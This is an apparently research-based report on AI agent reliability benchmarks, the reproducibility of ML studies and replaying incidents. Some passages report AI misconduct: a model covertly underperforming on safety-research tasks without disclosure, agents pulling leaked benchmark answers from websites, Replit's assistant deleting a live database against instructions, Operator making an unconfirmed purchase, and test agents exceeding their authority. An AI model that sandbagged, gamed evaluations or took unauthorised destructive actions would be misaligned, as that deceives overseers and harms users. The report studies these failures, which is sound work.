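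For the tools, the researchers made calls fail at random with probability 0.2, most often through timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success, before the agent sees an error. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 percent, so the test was milder than it sounds, and only about 2 percent of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

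The format changes were ones a software update might make. A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber". A person would hardly notice, but an agent that relies on the exact format could misread the booking.

### Small gains in two years

Accuracy on τ-bench and GAIA rose steadily over 24 months of releases. Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. A copy of the tracker saved on 25 November 2026 still listed the same 15 models, none released after May.

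The tracker has separate pages for some models. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the oldest of the 15. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a comparison of two OpenAI models released about four months apart, and Princeton's *Provider* has the scores of Google's Gemini models. On the 26 airline tasks, five of these models scored as follows:

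| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
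| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Claude 3 Haiku's results show why reliability scores should be read alongside accuracy. The model failed about four tasks in five, yet its outcome consistency was higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's because repeatedly failing the same tasks counts as consistent. It also got a perfect score for prompt robustness because rewording requests did not lower its already very low accuracy.

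The differences in consistency are also tiny. The τ-bench figures seem to come from three runs per task, not the five in the published design, because 79.5 percent is 62 successes out of 78 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, a score of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 had the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks and mixed results on five. GPT-5.2 had the same result every time on 20 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. GPT-5.5 was therefore consistent on only two more tasks than the oldest model, from two years earlier, and that difference could easily be luck. This fits the claim that consistency has hardly improved, but 26 tasks are too few to reveal a modest improvement.

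GAIA is larger, and the tracker's GAIA page, Princeton's *Benchmark*, shows outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84. The least accurate agent, which answered 12.9 percent of the questions correctly, ties for the top consistency score with agents that got more than two-thirds right. Princeton's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Google's models did improve on GAIA, with overall reliability rising from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so "barely at all" is true of the field as a whole but not of every company.

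The researchers also found that agents chose similar kinds of action in repeated runs but took them in different orders. An auditor who compares two runs of the refund agent might find the same database searches and the same payment step, but with the identity check before the searches in one run and after them in the other. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suspect that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

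All these results depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes messages back and forth. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability scores.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

Most agents coped well with failing tools. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95 percent of their normal accuracy. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more, with prompt robustness ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a score of 0.69 means that accuracy fell from 47 to about 32 percent when the questions read like a hurried user's messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell less, from 79 to about 70 percent.

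Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than rephrased requests. The tests probably account for part of this difference, since the software hid most of the faults from the agents, while every reworded request reached them. But the sensitivity to wording is real, and earlier researchers had already measured it in language models, though mostly as a separate problem rather than as part of reliability.

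On τ-bench, rewording did little harm to most of the newer models. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has only a few tools to choose from, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, however the passenger phrases the request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. If they are right, odd phrasing would harm a narrow refund agent less than a general assistant.

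The prompt score can miss some of the harm, though, because it compares only totals. Suppose an agent decides 60 of 100 requests correctly in formal English and 60 in casual English, but 20 of the requests it gets right in each style are ones it gets wrong in the other. Its prompt robustness would be 1.00, although 40 passengers would get a different decision if they wrote in the other style. A regulator concerned about equal treatment should compare the decisions request by request, and run the original wording several times to see how many decisions change even when the wording doesn't.

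Chance also lowers the score. The researchers cap it at 1, so an agent that by chance does a little worse on the reworded tasks loses points, but one that does a little better gains none.

### Knowing when it will fail

A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about its discount for people travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the chatbot gave no indication of uncertainty and had no way to pass the question to someone who knew the policy.

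The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, to test whether agents can recognise their own mistakes. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80. But an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of all tasks could be well calibrated by rating every task at 80, which would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and random guessing would score 0.5.

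The researchers found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the score for Google's Flash model fell from 0.77 in version 2.5 to 0.57 in version 3.5. Discrimination matters more for an airline, because it needs confidence ratings it can use to pick out the doubtful cases and send them to a human.

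Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be 100 percent sure would get a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy, because the only gap between its confidence and its results would be its error rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash is close to this on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 80.8 percent, a calibration score of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.82. Its discrimination score of 0.52 is about what guessing would give. GPT-5.5 has almost the same accuracy but scores 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination, so its confidence ratings do help distinguish its successes from its failures.

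This also affects the overall reliability score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.89 on τ-bench, and about five-sixths of the increase came from the Brier score. The researchers describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it. Without the Brier score, the gain in reliability would look even smaller than they say.

### Fewer broken rules

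GPT-4o assessed safety by checking the records of the agents' work for violations. On τ-bench, it looked for cases where an agent changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped the identity check, or let a customer persuade it to ignore a policy.

The newer models improved most at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 percent of its runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6 percent. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for all models, which is a concern for an airline that wants an agent to handle refunds.

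Some of the remaining violations were of medium or high severity. The researchers score low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.60, though there were only about five of them.

All of these results rely on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. The researchers list this as a limitation and plan to have people check the safety scores in future work. If GPT-4o is worse at spotting the subtler violations of newer models, the improvement would look larger than it is.

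### Errors in the tests themselves

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tasks in the τ-bench airline set because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8 percent on the full set and 71.8 percent on the clean one, and its calibration rises from 0.56 to 0.77. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

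Errors in a benchmark can also hide a system's unreliability, as Vendrow and colleagues argued in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). If a benchmark lists wrong answers for 5 percent of its questions, people may treat a score of 95 percent as perfect and blame the benchmark for the remaining errors. A system that makes real mistakes on easy questions can then appear to make none.

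GAIA had a different problem, which was leaked answers. Princeton researchers found that the correct answer was in a file the agents could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark they were working on, and copies of the answers were available online. In many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted them. The researchers have since removed the answers and folder names and blocked common sites with copies. A leak like this can inflate reliability as well as accuracy, since an answer copied from a website stays the same however the question is worded.

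### The same work for a different purpose

The Princeton tests try to keep the meaning of a task fixed while changing its surface, whereas OpenAI changed the task's stated purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), it gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presented as research to make AI either safer or more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version, and it did not say that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

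That is 10/16, or about 0.63, when expressed like the Princeton robustness scores. All 15 agents scored higher than this for reworded questions on GAIA. The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

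To find the problem, the testers had to suspect that the purpose mattered and then vary it. Repeating the safety tasks would not have revealed the problem, because the model might have failed them quite consistently, and correcting the typos in the instructions would not have revealed it either. Someone testing the refund agent would similarly have to think of comparing, for example, passengers who mention a lawyer with passengers who don't.

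### Will capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that capable agents will be reliable anyway by saying that this holds only at perfect accuracy. An agent that hardly ever fails must still be largely consistent, because its true outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is its average accuracy. This minimum is the score it would get if every task were equally hard for it. At 99 percent accuracy, the minimum is 0.96, and at 95 percent it is 0.81. At 80 percent, roughly where the best agents in the study are, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone tells us little about how consistent these agents are.

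High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness. An agent can answer every question correctly and still fail when someone rewords them, because the benchmark tests only the original wording.

The GAIA results partly support the objection. The four most accurate agents were also the four most reliable overall. But the fifth most reliable agent answered only 25.7 percent of the questions correctly, and its reliability score of 0.82 was the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2 percent correctly. Zhou and colleagues went further in *Nature* in 2024, reporting that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable, though the models they studied are now old.

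*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that even the best agents often fail when given the same task repeatedly. Toloka, which sells data and tests to AI developers, tested 18 models on office tasks it has never published. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 52 percent of the tasks in all five runs. This figure alone doesn't show whether the agent lacks capability or consistency. An agent that always solves the same 52 percent of tasks would get this score, and so would one that solves every task 88 percent of the time, since 0.88⁵ is about 0.53.

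In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same visible settings, in both single and repeated runs. Toloka ran the two models at different times and can't rule out hidden changes in OpenAI's service, and other tests may rank the models differently. But the result is a reason not to assume that each new model will be at least as reliable at a given job as the one before.

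OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence against the objection. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well whatever purpose the instructions gave, while the performance of the more capable GPT-6 Astra depended on the purpose. Greater capability may even have made the problem possible, if a model has to understand what its work is for before it can have doubts about it. That explanation is speculative, but no one could have predicted the difference from the two models' accuracy on ordinary coding tasks.

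### Better scores and better service

Rabanser and colleagues think their measures could have given early warning of several real failures. A test of harm severity might have caught the failure of an AI assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a company's live database against instructions. A test of compliance might have caught that of OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without asking the user to confirm. But the researchers matched measures to failures they already knew about. To catch the Replit failure before release, a tester would have needed to think of a scenario in which the assistant had access to a live database and a reason to delete it.

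They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing what causes the failures. For example, a refund agent that refused every request would have perfect outcome consistency and would never pay out the wrong amount.

Even genuine improvements in a score may not carry over to other kinds of reliability. A Stanford University laboratory examined this with more than 500 image-recognition models, in work that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded and published. The models identified animal species, looked for cancer in medical images, or classified land use in satellite images. The researchers measured accuracy on images like those in training, accuracy on slightly different images, recognition of entirely unfamiliar images, calibration, and resistance to images altered to fool the model.

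They then tried many changes to the training data, model design and training procedure. Almost every change improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models better at handling slightly different images but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to recognise unfamiliar ones.

Encouragingly, developers can apparently improve one measure without damaging the others. But if improving one of the five measures rarely improves the others, it may not improve an untested one either, such as how well the system works in a real hospital. CSET concludes that no single test can establish reliability, and that regulators should decide which aspects matter for each use.

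Training models first on a related general task and then on the specific one did improve them more broadly. They scored over 10 percent better on a combination of the measures, but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. Developers of language models already train them this way, so the agents in the Princeton study already had this advantage and still varied from run to run. Unlike agents, image classifiers don't use tools or work through many steps, and nobody has shown that the measures for agents are equally unrelated. Until someone tests this, an airline that improves its agent's handling of typos should check separately whether the agent is also better at refunding the right amount.

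## Attempts to reproduce published AI research

Most of the evidence about how AI systems vary comes from published studies, and other researchers can't always reproduce their results. Some researchers have investigated this by checking how much of the information needed to repeat a study is in the paper. Others have repeated the studies and compared the results, or searched the code and data for errors that undermine the conclusions. People quote figures from all three kinds of work as "reproducibility rates", although a paper can do well on one measure and badly on another.

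### What papers disclose

In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) checked 400 papers from two leading AI conference series between 2013 and 2016 for documentation of 16 items, such as the training data, hardware and code. The 325 papers with experiments documented about a quarter of the items on average, and none documented all 16.

Papers in this audit scored an average of 26 percent on five items about the method: an outline of the program, and explicit mentions of the problem, the goal, the research method and the research questions. A paper got no credit for an obvious research question unless its authors called it one, which happened in only 6 percent of papers, as Gundersen notes in his OECD essay. Later papers quote the 26 percent as an estimate of how much AI research others can reproduce, but it doesn't cover code or data, and Gundersen and Kjensmo didn't try to reproduce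 anything.

Gaps in a paper's documentation mainly show how hard its result would be to check, not whether the result is false. A researcher who forgets to name her hardware may still have reported the right number, and someone else may be able to fill the gap with a sensible guess or an email. Complete documentation doesn't prove that a result is correct, since it can accurately describe a mistaken analysis.

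In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) audited 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used language models for programming and related work. Only 13.3 percent had none of the problems they looked for. About 36 percent had missing or incomplete code, and about as many had licensing or access problems, such as relying on a company's private model. In 32 percent, the exact version of the model, the data or the software was missing.

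Missing versions have become more common, rising from 26 percent of the papers up to 2023 to 40 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because most of the newer papers come from three top conferences and the older ones come from a wider mix, but one would expect papers from top conferences to have fewer missing versions.

### Doing the study again

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the largest attempt of this kind. Raff tried to write his own code for the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims, with some leeway for large numbers. For example, if the authors said their method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough. He succeeded with 162 papers,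 or 63.5 percent.

Raff then compared the papers he had reproduced with those he hadn't. He succeeded more often with papers that specified the method's settings and less often with papers that had many equations per page. Released code made no detectable difference, which is unsurprising because he didn't use it. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers. The strongest factor was readability, but he measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, so this result partly restates that some papers were easier to implement.

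These results depend on one person's skills and interests. Raff chose many of the papers for a software library he was writing, and some described famous methods that lecture notes also explain. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off, to reproduce, so he might have reproduced some of the papers he failed on if he had spent more time on them.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce, using the original code and data where they could. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They counted an attempt as a full success if every experiment they completed gave the original result or supported the original conclusion.

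| What the original researchers had shared | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team reproduced 86 percent of the papers with shared code at least partly, compared with 33 percent of the others. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of papers with code would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. A partial reproduction could cover very little of a paper. One paper counted as a partial success because one of its 68 experiments matched, although seven others failed and the team ran out of time for the rest.

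Gundersen and colleagues suspect that Raff's reproduction rate of 63.5 percent is too high. They also write that it rose to 84 percent after he contacted authors, but this misreads his result, because the 84 percent covers only papers whose authors replied. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't, which is 46 percent of the 50. That is lower than 63.5 percent, presumably because he wrote mostly about papers that were giving him trouble. The large difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the replies caused it, since authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers.

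### The same method with another seed

A second team can follow the instructions exactly and still get a different result by chance. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged cheetah to run by trial and error. They did this ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.0016, and anyone who saw only the averages would have concluded that they came from two different methods.

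Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and most of these splits would probably show a smaller difference. The experiment shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. The risk was still real for published work, since according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers on this kind of learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

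Besides chance, results depended on which program a researcher used. Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs that were all supposed to implement one method, called TRPO. With networks of the same size, the cheetah scored 1,939 on average with one program, 834 with another and 205 with the third. A researcher could make her own method look better by comparing it with the lowest-scoring program.

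The ranking of the methods also changed from task to task. TRPO performed worst of four methods on the cheetah but best on three other simulated robots, so a paper that tested only the cheetah would have given the wrong impression of TRPO.

### When the code reruns and the conclusion is wrong

Researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. If information from the test data reaches the model during training, its score will be too high. This mistake is called data leakage.

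Suppose a researcher wants to predict civil wars from national income, but the income figure is missing for a third of her cases. Before she sets aside any test data, she has software fill each gap with the average income of the other cases that had the same outcome. Gaps in war years become $2,000, and gaps in peaceful years become $9,000. The model learns that exactly $2,000 means war, so it gets every filled-in test case right. Anyone who runs her code on her data will get the same high score, but the software can't fill gaps this way for next year, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

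In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan looked for leakage in 12 papers on civil war prediction that tested their predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models predict civil war much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. They found leaks in all four and in none of the other eight. In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, similar to the example above. In another, they had used variables that stood in for the outcome.

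Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, adds that the corrected models also did no better than simply predicting war if there was a war the previous year and peace otherwise.

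These four studies were reproducible by the expert group's 2019 definition, but Kapoor and Narayanan call them irreproducible because their own definition also requires a correct analysis. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, argues that under the narrower definition even a study with bugs in its code would count as reproducible. That objection is fair, but it seems clearer to keep the two faults apart because rerunning a study reveals missing files, while someone has to read the code to find a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan could read the code only because the researchers had shared everything, and the website notes that nobody could have caught these errors from the papers alone.

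Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews of machine learning in other fields and counted 294 papers with leaks across 17 fields. By May 2024, the count on their website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Papers in prestigious journals can also have leaks. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

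Leakage matters for claims about reliability because it hides how well a system performs on new inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study in which a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Such a model will score very well in testing, but it won't help a doctor with a patient who has no diagnosis yet.

### Studies of language models

The papers that Raff and Gundersen's team tried to reproduce are older than today's language models. For newer work, the best evidence is probably *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), by Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues. They began with 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences that reported experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used models from OpenAI, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 worked. The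 rest had missing scripts, conflicting software versions and other faults.

Angermeir and colleagues ran parts of the five working studies up to 30 times each. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within a range that held about 95 percent of their own results. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five studies, but two seemed partly reproducible.

Five studies are too few to conclude that none of this research is reproducible. Zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45 percent, by the same equation that gives the maximum failure rate after five trials without a failure. The team did not get as far as comparing results for the other 64 papers that used OpenAI's models.

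Some of the figures also show that the test was stricter for steady results than for noisy ones:

| Task | In the paper | In the reruns | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | No |
| Translating programs from Go, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% | No |
| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Yes |
| Interpreting log files from a Mac, one of two scores | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | No |

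The log-file result failed even though the reruns came within about two points of it and were slightly better. The security result passed because the reruns varied so much that almost any figure would have fit. The translation results matter more to a reader who wants to rely on the studies, because the published success rates were about 30 points higher than those in the reruns.

Nobody knows what caused that gap. The translation paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a version themselves. The original researchers may have used a different version, the software around the model may have differed, or the original figures may have been wrong. If the paper had given the version, the first of these explanations would have been easy to check.

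*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 100 machine-learning papers. Depending on the paper, the agents had to run the study, retrain its model or reimplement its method. An attempt succeeded if its audit score was at least 8. An agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the papers, while agents using Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 13 and 10. The DeepSeek agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers when it had to run the study, 27 percent when it had to retrain the model and 12 percent when it had to reimplement the method.

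That order is expected, although the three groups contain different papers, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The rates probably depend more on the agents than on the papers. The DeepSeek agent used only about a quarter of the computing time it was allowed. It did worst on the papers with the largest allowance, 96 hours on a powerful GPU, of which it used 13.5 percent. A more persistent agent might well have reproduced more of these papers.

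### Results that nobody can rerun

A study that uses a hosted model may not be fully reproducible, even with perfect documentation, because the provider can withdraw the model. OpenAI retired Codex, its family of models for writing code, in 2023. One of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated had relied mostly on a Codex model, code-davinci-002, so they could repeat only a smaller part that used GPT-3.5. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 studies that had looked complete. This was the only obstacle the team met that is specific to commercial models, and it could not be removed by fixing the code.

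The Codex study was about a way to improve summaries of computer code by adding extra information to the prompt. When Angermeir and colleagues tried it with a GPT-3.5 version that was still available, it slightly improved summaries of Java programs but worsened those of Python and PHP programs. The original study had reported better results for those two languages. That finding may have been wrong, or it may have been true only of the model version used at the time. Nobody can tell which, because that version can no longer be run.

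OpenAI tells customers that a "pinned model is stable", meaning that OpenAI won't make changes that affect the output of a dated version. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice. The promise also doesn't commit OpenAI to keep offering the version. A scientist whose paper is challenged two years after publication needs the version to be both unchanged and still available.

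Researchers can reduce the harm from losing access to a model by saving every output. If the inspector keeps the agent's replies to all her refund requests, the airline can still check her count of approvals after the model is gone. It can't test whether new runs would give a similar approval rate, so it has to trust how she collected the replies.

Testing several models would also help, because a finding that holds for three models is less likely to be lost if one becomes unavailable. About half of the 85 papers tested more than one. Angermeir and colleagues saw no sign that testing several models or naming the exact version made a study more reproducible, but with only five working studies, they could hardly have detected such an effect.

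### Which remedies work

Large AI conferences now ask researchers to fill in checklists about what they have shared. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pineau and colleagues, which found more public code after two of the conferences introduced a checklist. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase would have happened anyway. The checklists also encourage researchers to release code but don't require it. Researchers claim to release code for only 46 percent of papers, according to a 2023 count that Gundersen and colleagues also cite.

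It isn't clear that checklists cover the right things. Raff found that papers that specified their settings were easier to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues found no such link, and at least partly reproduced four of the six papers that left settings out. Poor information about data was the biggest obstacle in their study. In five cases, the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. Shared code may explain part of the disagreement about settings, since readers can often find the settings in the code. But with only 22 papers in the Gundersen study, the disagreement may just be chance.

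Ordinary checklists don't address leakage, so Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a form with 21 questions in which researchers must argue that their test data stayed separate. They say it would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but this is weak evidence because they already knew what those errors were. A researcher who doesn't understand leakage could also fill in the form wrongly, and reviewers can't verify the answers without the code. Nineteen researchers in computer science, mathematics, social science and health research produced a broader checklist, Princeton University's *REFORMS*. Their agreement is a reason to take the list seriously, but only a trial could show that it reduces errors.

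There is better evidence for sharing code, since Gundersen and colleagues had much more success with papers that did so. It hardly mattered whether the code was well documented or even complete, because a person with 40 hours can work around many such problems. Angermeir and colleagues found that 13 of their 18 code packages didn't work, but they did not ask the original authors for help, and they wanted to rerun the studies rather than rewrite them. Together, these results suggest that code is valuable mainly as a precise description of what the researchers did, and that people shouldn't expect it to run.

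Some journals and conferences award badges to papers whose code and data meet certain standards. The ACM has different badges for materials that are publicly available, materials that its reviewers have examined, and results that a separate study has confirmed. None of the 85 papers had a badge for confirmed results. About half of those with a badge for reusable materials failed to meet its requirements a year later, because the materials were incomplete, didn't work or lacked instructions. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of the 2025 papers with a badge were missing version information. Reviewers can check only whether something works on the day they try it, and software keeps changing after that. A date on the badge would show when the materials were checked, and a second check after a year would show whether they still work.

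Open weights solve the problem of withdrawn models, because anyone can keep a copy, but they don't supply missing scripts or prevent leakage. Angermeir and colleagues tested only studies that used OpenAI's models, so their work can't show whether studies of open-weight models are more reproducible overall. Weights alone also don't let outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does. Gundersen and colleagues worry that when a language model's code and training data are both secret, outside researchers can't investigate what causes an effect.

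### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Sharing code takes time, and universities reward it less than new papers. Reproducing results takes even longer. Gundersen and colleagues ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers they tried to reproduce, and few universities could afford to retrain a large language model just to see whether the results match.

But much of the research on language models doesn't involve training one. Angermeir and colleagues repeated five studies for less than $600 in total, and four of them cost $40 or less for 30 runs. The main burden was repairing other people's code, which the original researchers could have prevented with less work while they still remembered how the code worked.

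Automation may also reduce the labour. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports on language models that reanalysed data from published studies. For studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, the models reached the original conclusion in 95 percent of cases and the humans in 83 percent. The models recovered the size of the original effect in 40 percent of cases, and the humans in 28 percent. These figures measure agreement with the original study, so repeating the original researchers' mistake counts as a success. The paper recommends using such models for screening, with experts making the final judgement.

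Secrecy is harder to overcome. Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, note that companies may lose a competitive advantage if others can reproduce their work. In medicine, the obstacle is often patients' privacy. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 257 papers on computer analysis of medical scans, only 16 of which shared their data or used public data. Gundersen and colleagues would make sharing the default, require researchers to justify any exception, and let journals reject papers whose reasons are poor. This seems reasonable, since it would let a hospital withhold scans to protect its patients without excusing researchers who simply neglected to upload their code.

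Other people may also misuse what researchers share. Raff gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model about which OpenAI withheld information and data in 2019 because of security concerns. Outsiders were soon trying to reproduce it anyway. The concern about misuse is greatest for the weights of a capable model, because nobody can take them back once they are public. Letting a few chosen outsiders examine such a model avoids that risk, but everyone else then has to trust those outsiders' judgment.

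Neither secrecy nor fear of misuse explains most of the gaps that the audits found. Reporting which version of GPT-4 a study used reveals nothing useful to a competitor or a criminal, yet 10 of the 18 code packages that Angermeir and colleagues examined omitted this information.

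## Incidents investigated by running them again

Researchers planning a study can decide in advance to keep the code, the data and the model version, but incidents are unplanned, so investigators have to rely on whatever records exist. Those records are sometimes enough, but to find out how likely an incident is to recur, or which of several possible causes mattered, investigators usually have to run the system again.

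### What a case report can show without a replay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal didn't need to run the airline's chatbot again. It had to decide whether one passenger had received wrong information and lost money by relying on it, and it could settle most of that from the record of one conversation. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and another page of the airline's website gave the opposite rule. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

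The ruling doesn't show how many other passengers got the same answer. The chatbot may have misstated the rule every time, perhaps because someone had given it an outdated policy, or it may have done so once in a thousand conversations. The airline would need to know which to fix the fault, and it could have found out by sending the chatbot the passenger's question a few hundred times.

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels and attribute the chatbot's mistake mainly to the first, faults in a technical component. They find faults on all four levels in recent security tests where AI agents attacked real computer systems. Agents found a way onto the internet, continued past the point where they should have stopped, and did things they had no authority to do, while the people running the tests had too little control over them. With so many possible causes, investigators can't tell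 from a record of what happened which one mattered most.

### What a replay needs

A replay is a new run of a recorded incident, either unchanged or with one element altered. Suppose the refund agent pays €4,000 to the wrong passenger. The investigator loads the log up to the step before the payment and runs the agent from there a hundred times. If it pays the wrong passenger in 70 of those runs, the mistake wasn't a fluke. She then deletes a confusing note from the booking record and runs the agent another hundred times. If it now makes the mistake in five runs, the note was a large part of the cause.

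To do this, she needs the same version of the model, and if the model is hosted, she depends on the provider to keep that version available. She needs a complete log, including the output of every tool, because the agent read all of it before it acted. She also needs the same tools and environment, or a convincing imitation of them. A replay connected to the real payment system could send another €4,000 each time.

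She needs many runs to estimate the failure rate. She is looking at this payment because it went wrong, so it shows only that the rate isn't zero.

The failure rate also depends on where the replay starts. Suppose the agent opens the wrong booking in one run out of 50 and then always pays. Replays from the beginning would fail 2 percent of the time, and replays from the wrong booking would fail 100 percent of the time. The airline should use the 2 percent figure to estimate its losses and the 100 percent figure to decide whether it needs a check just before payment.

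### The July 2026 security test

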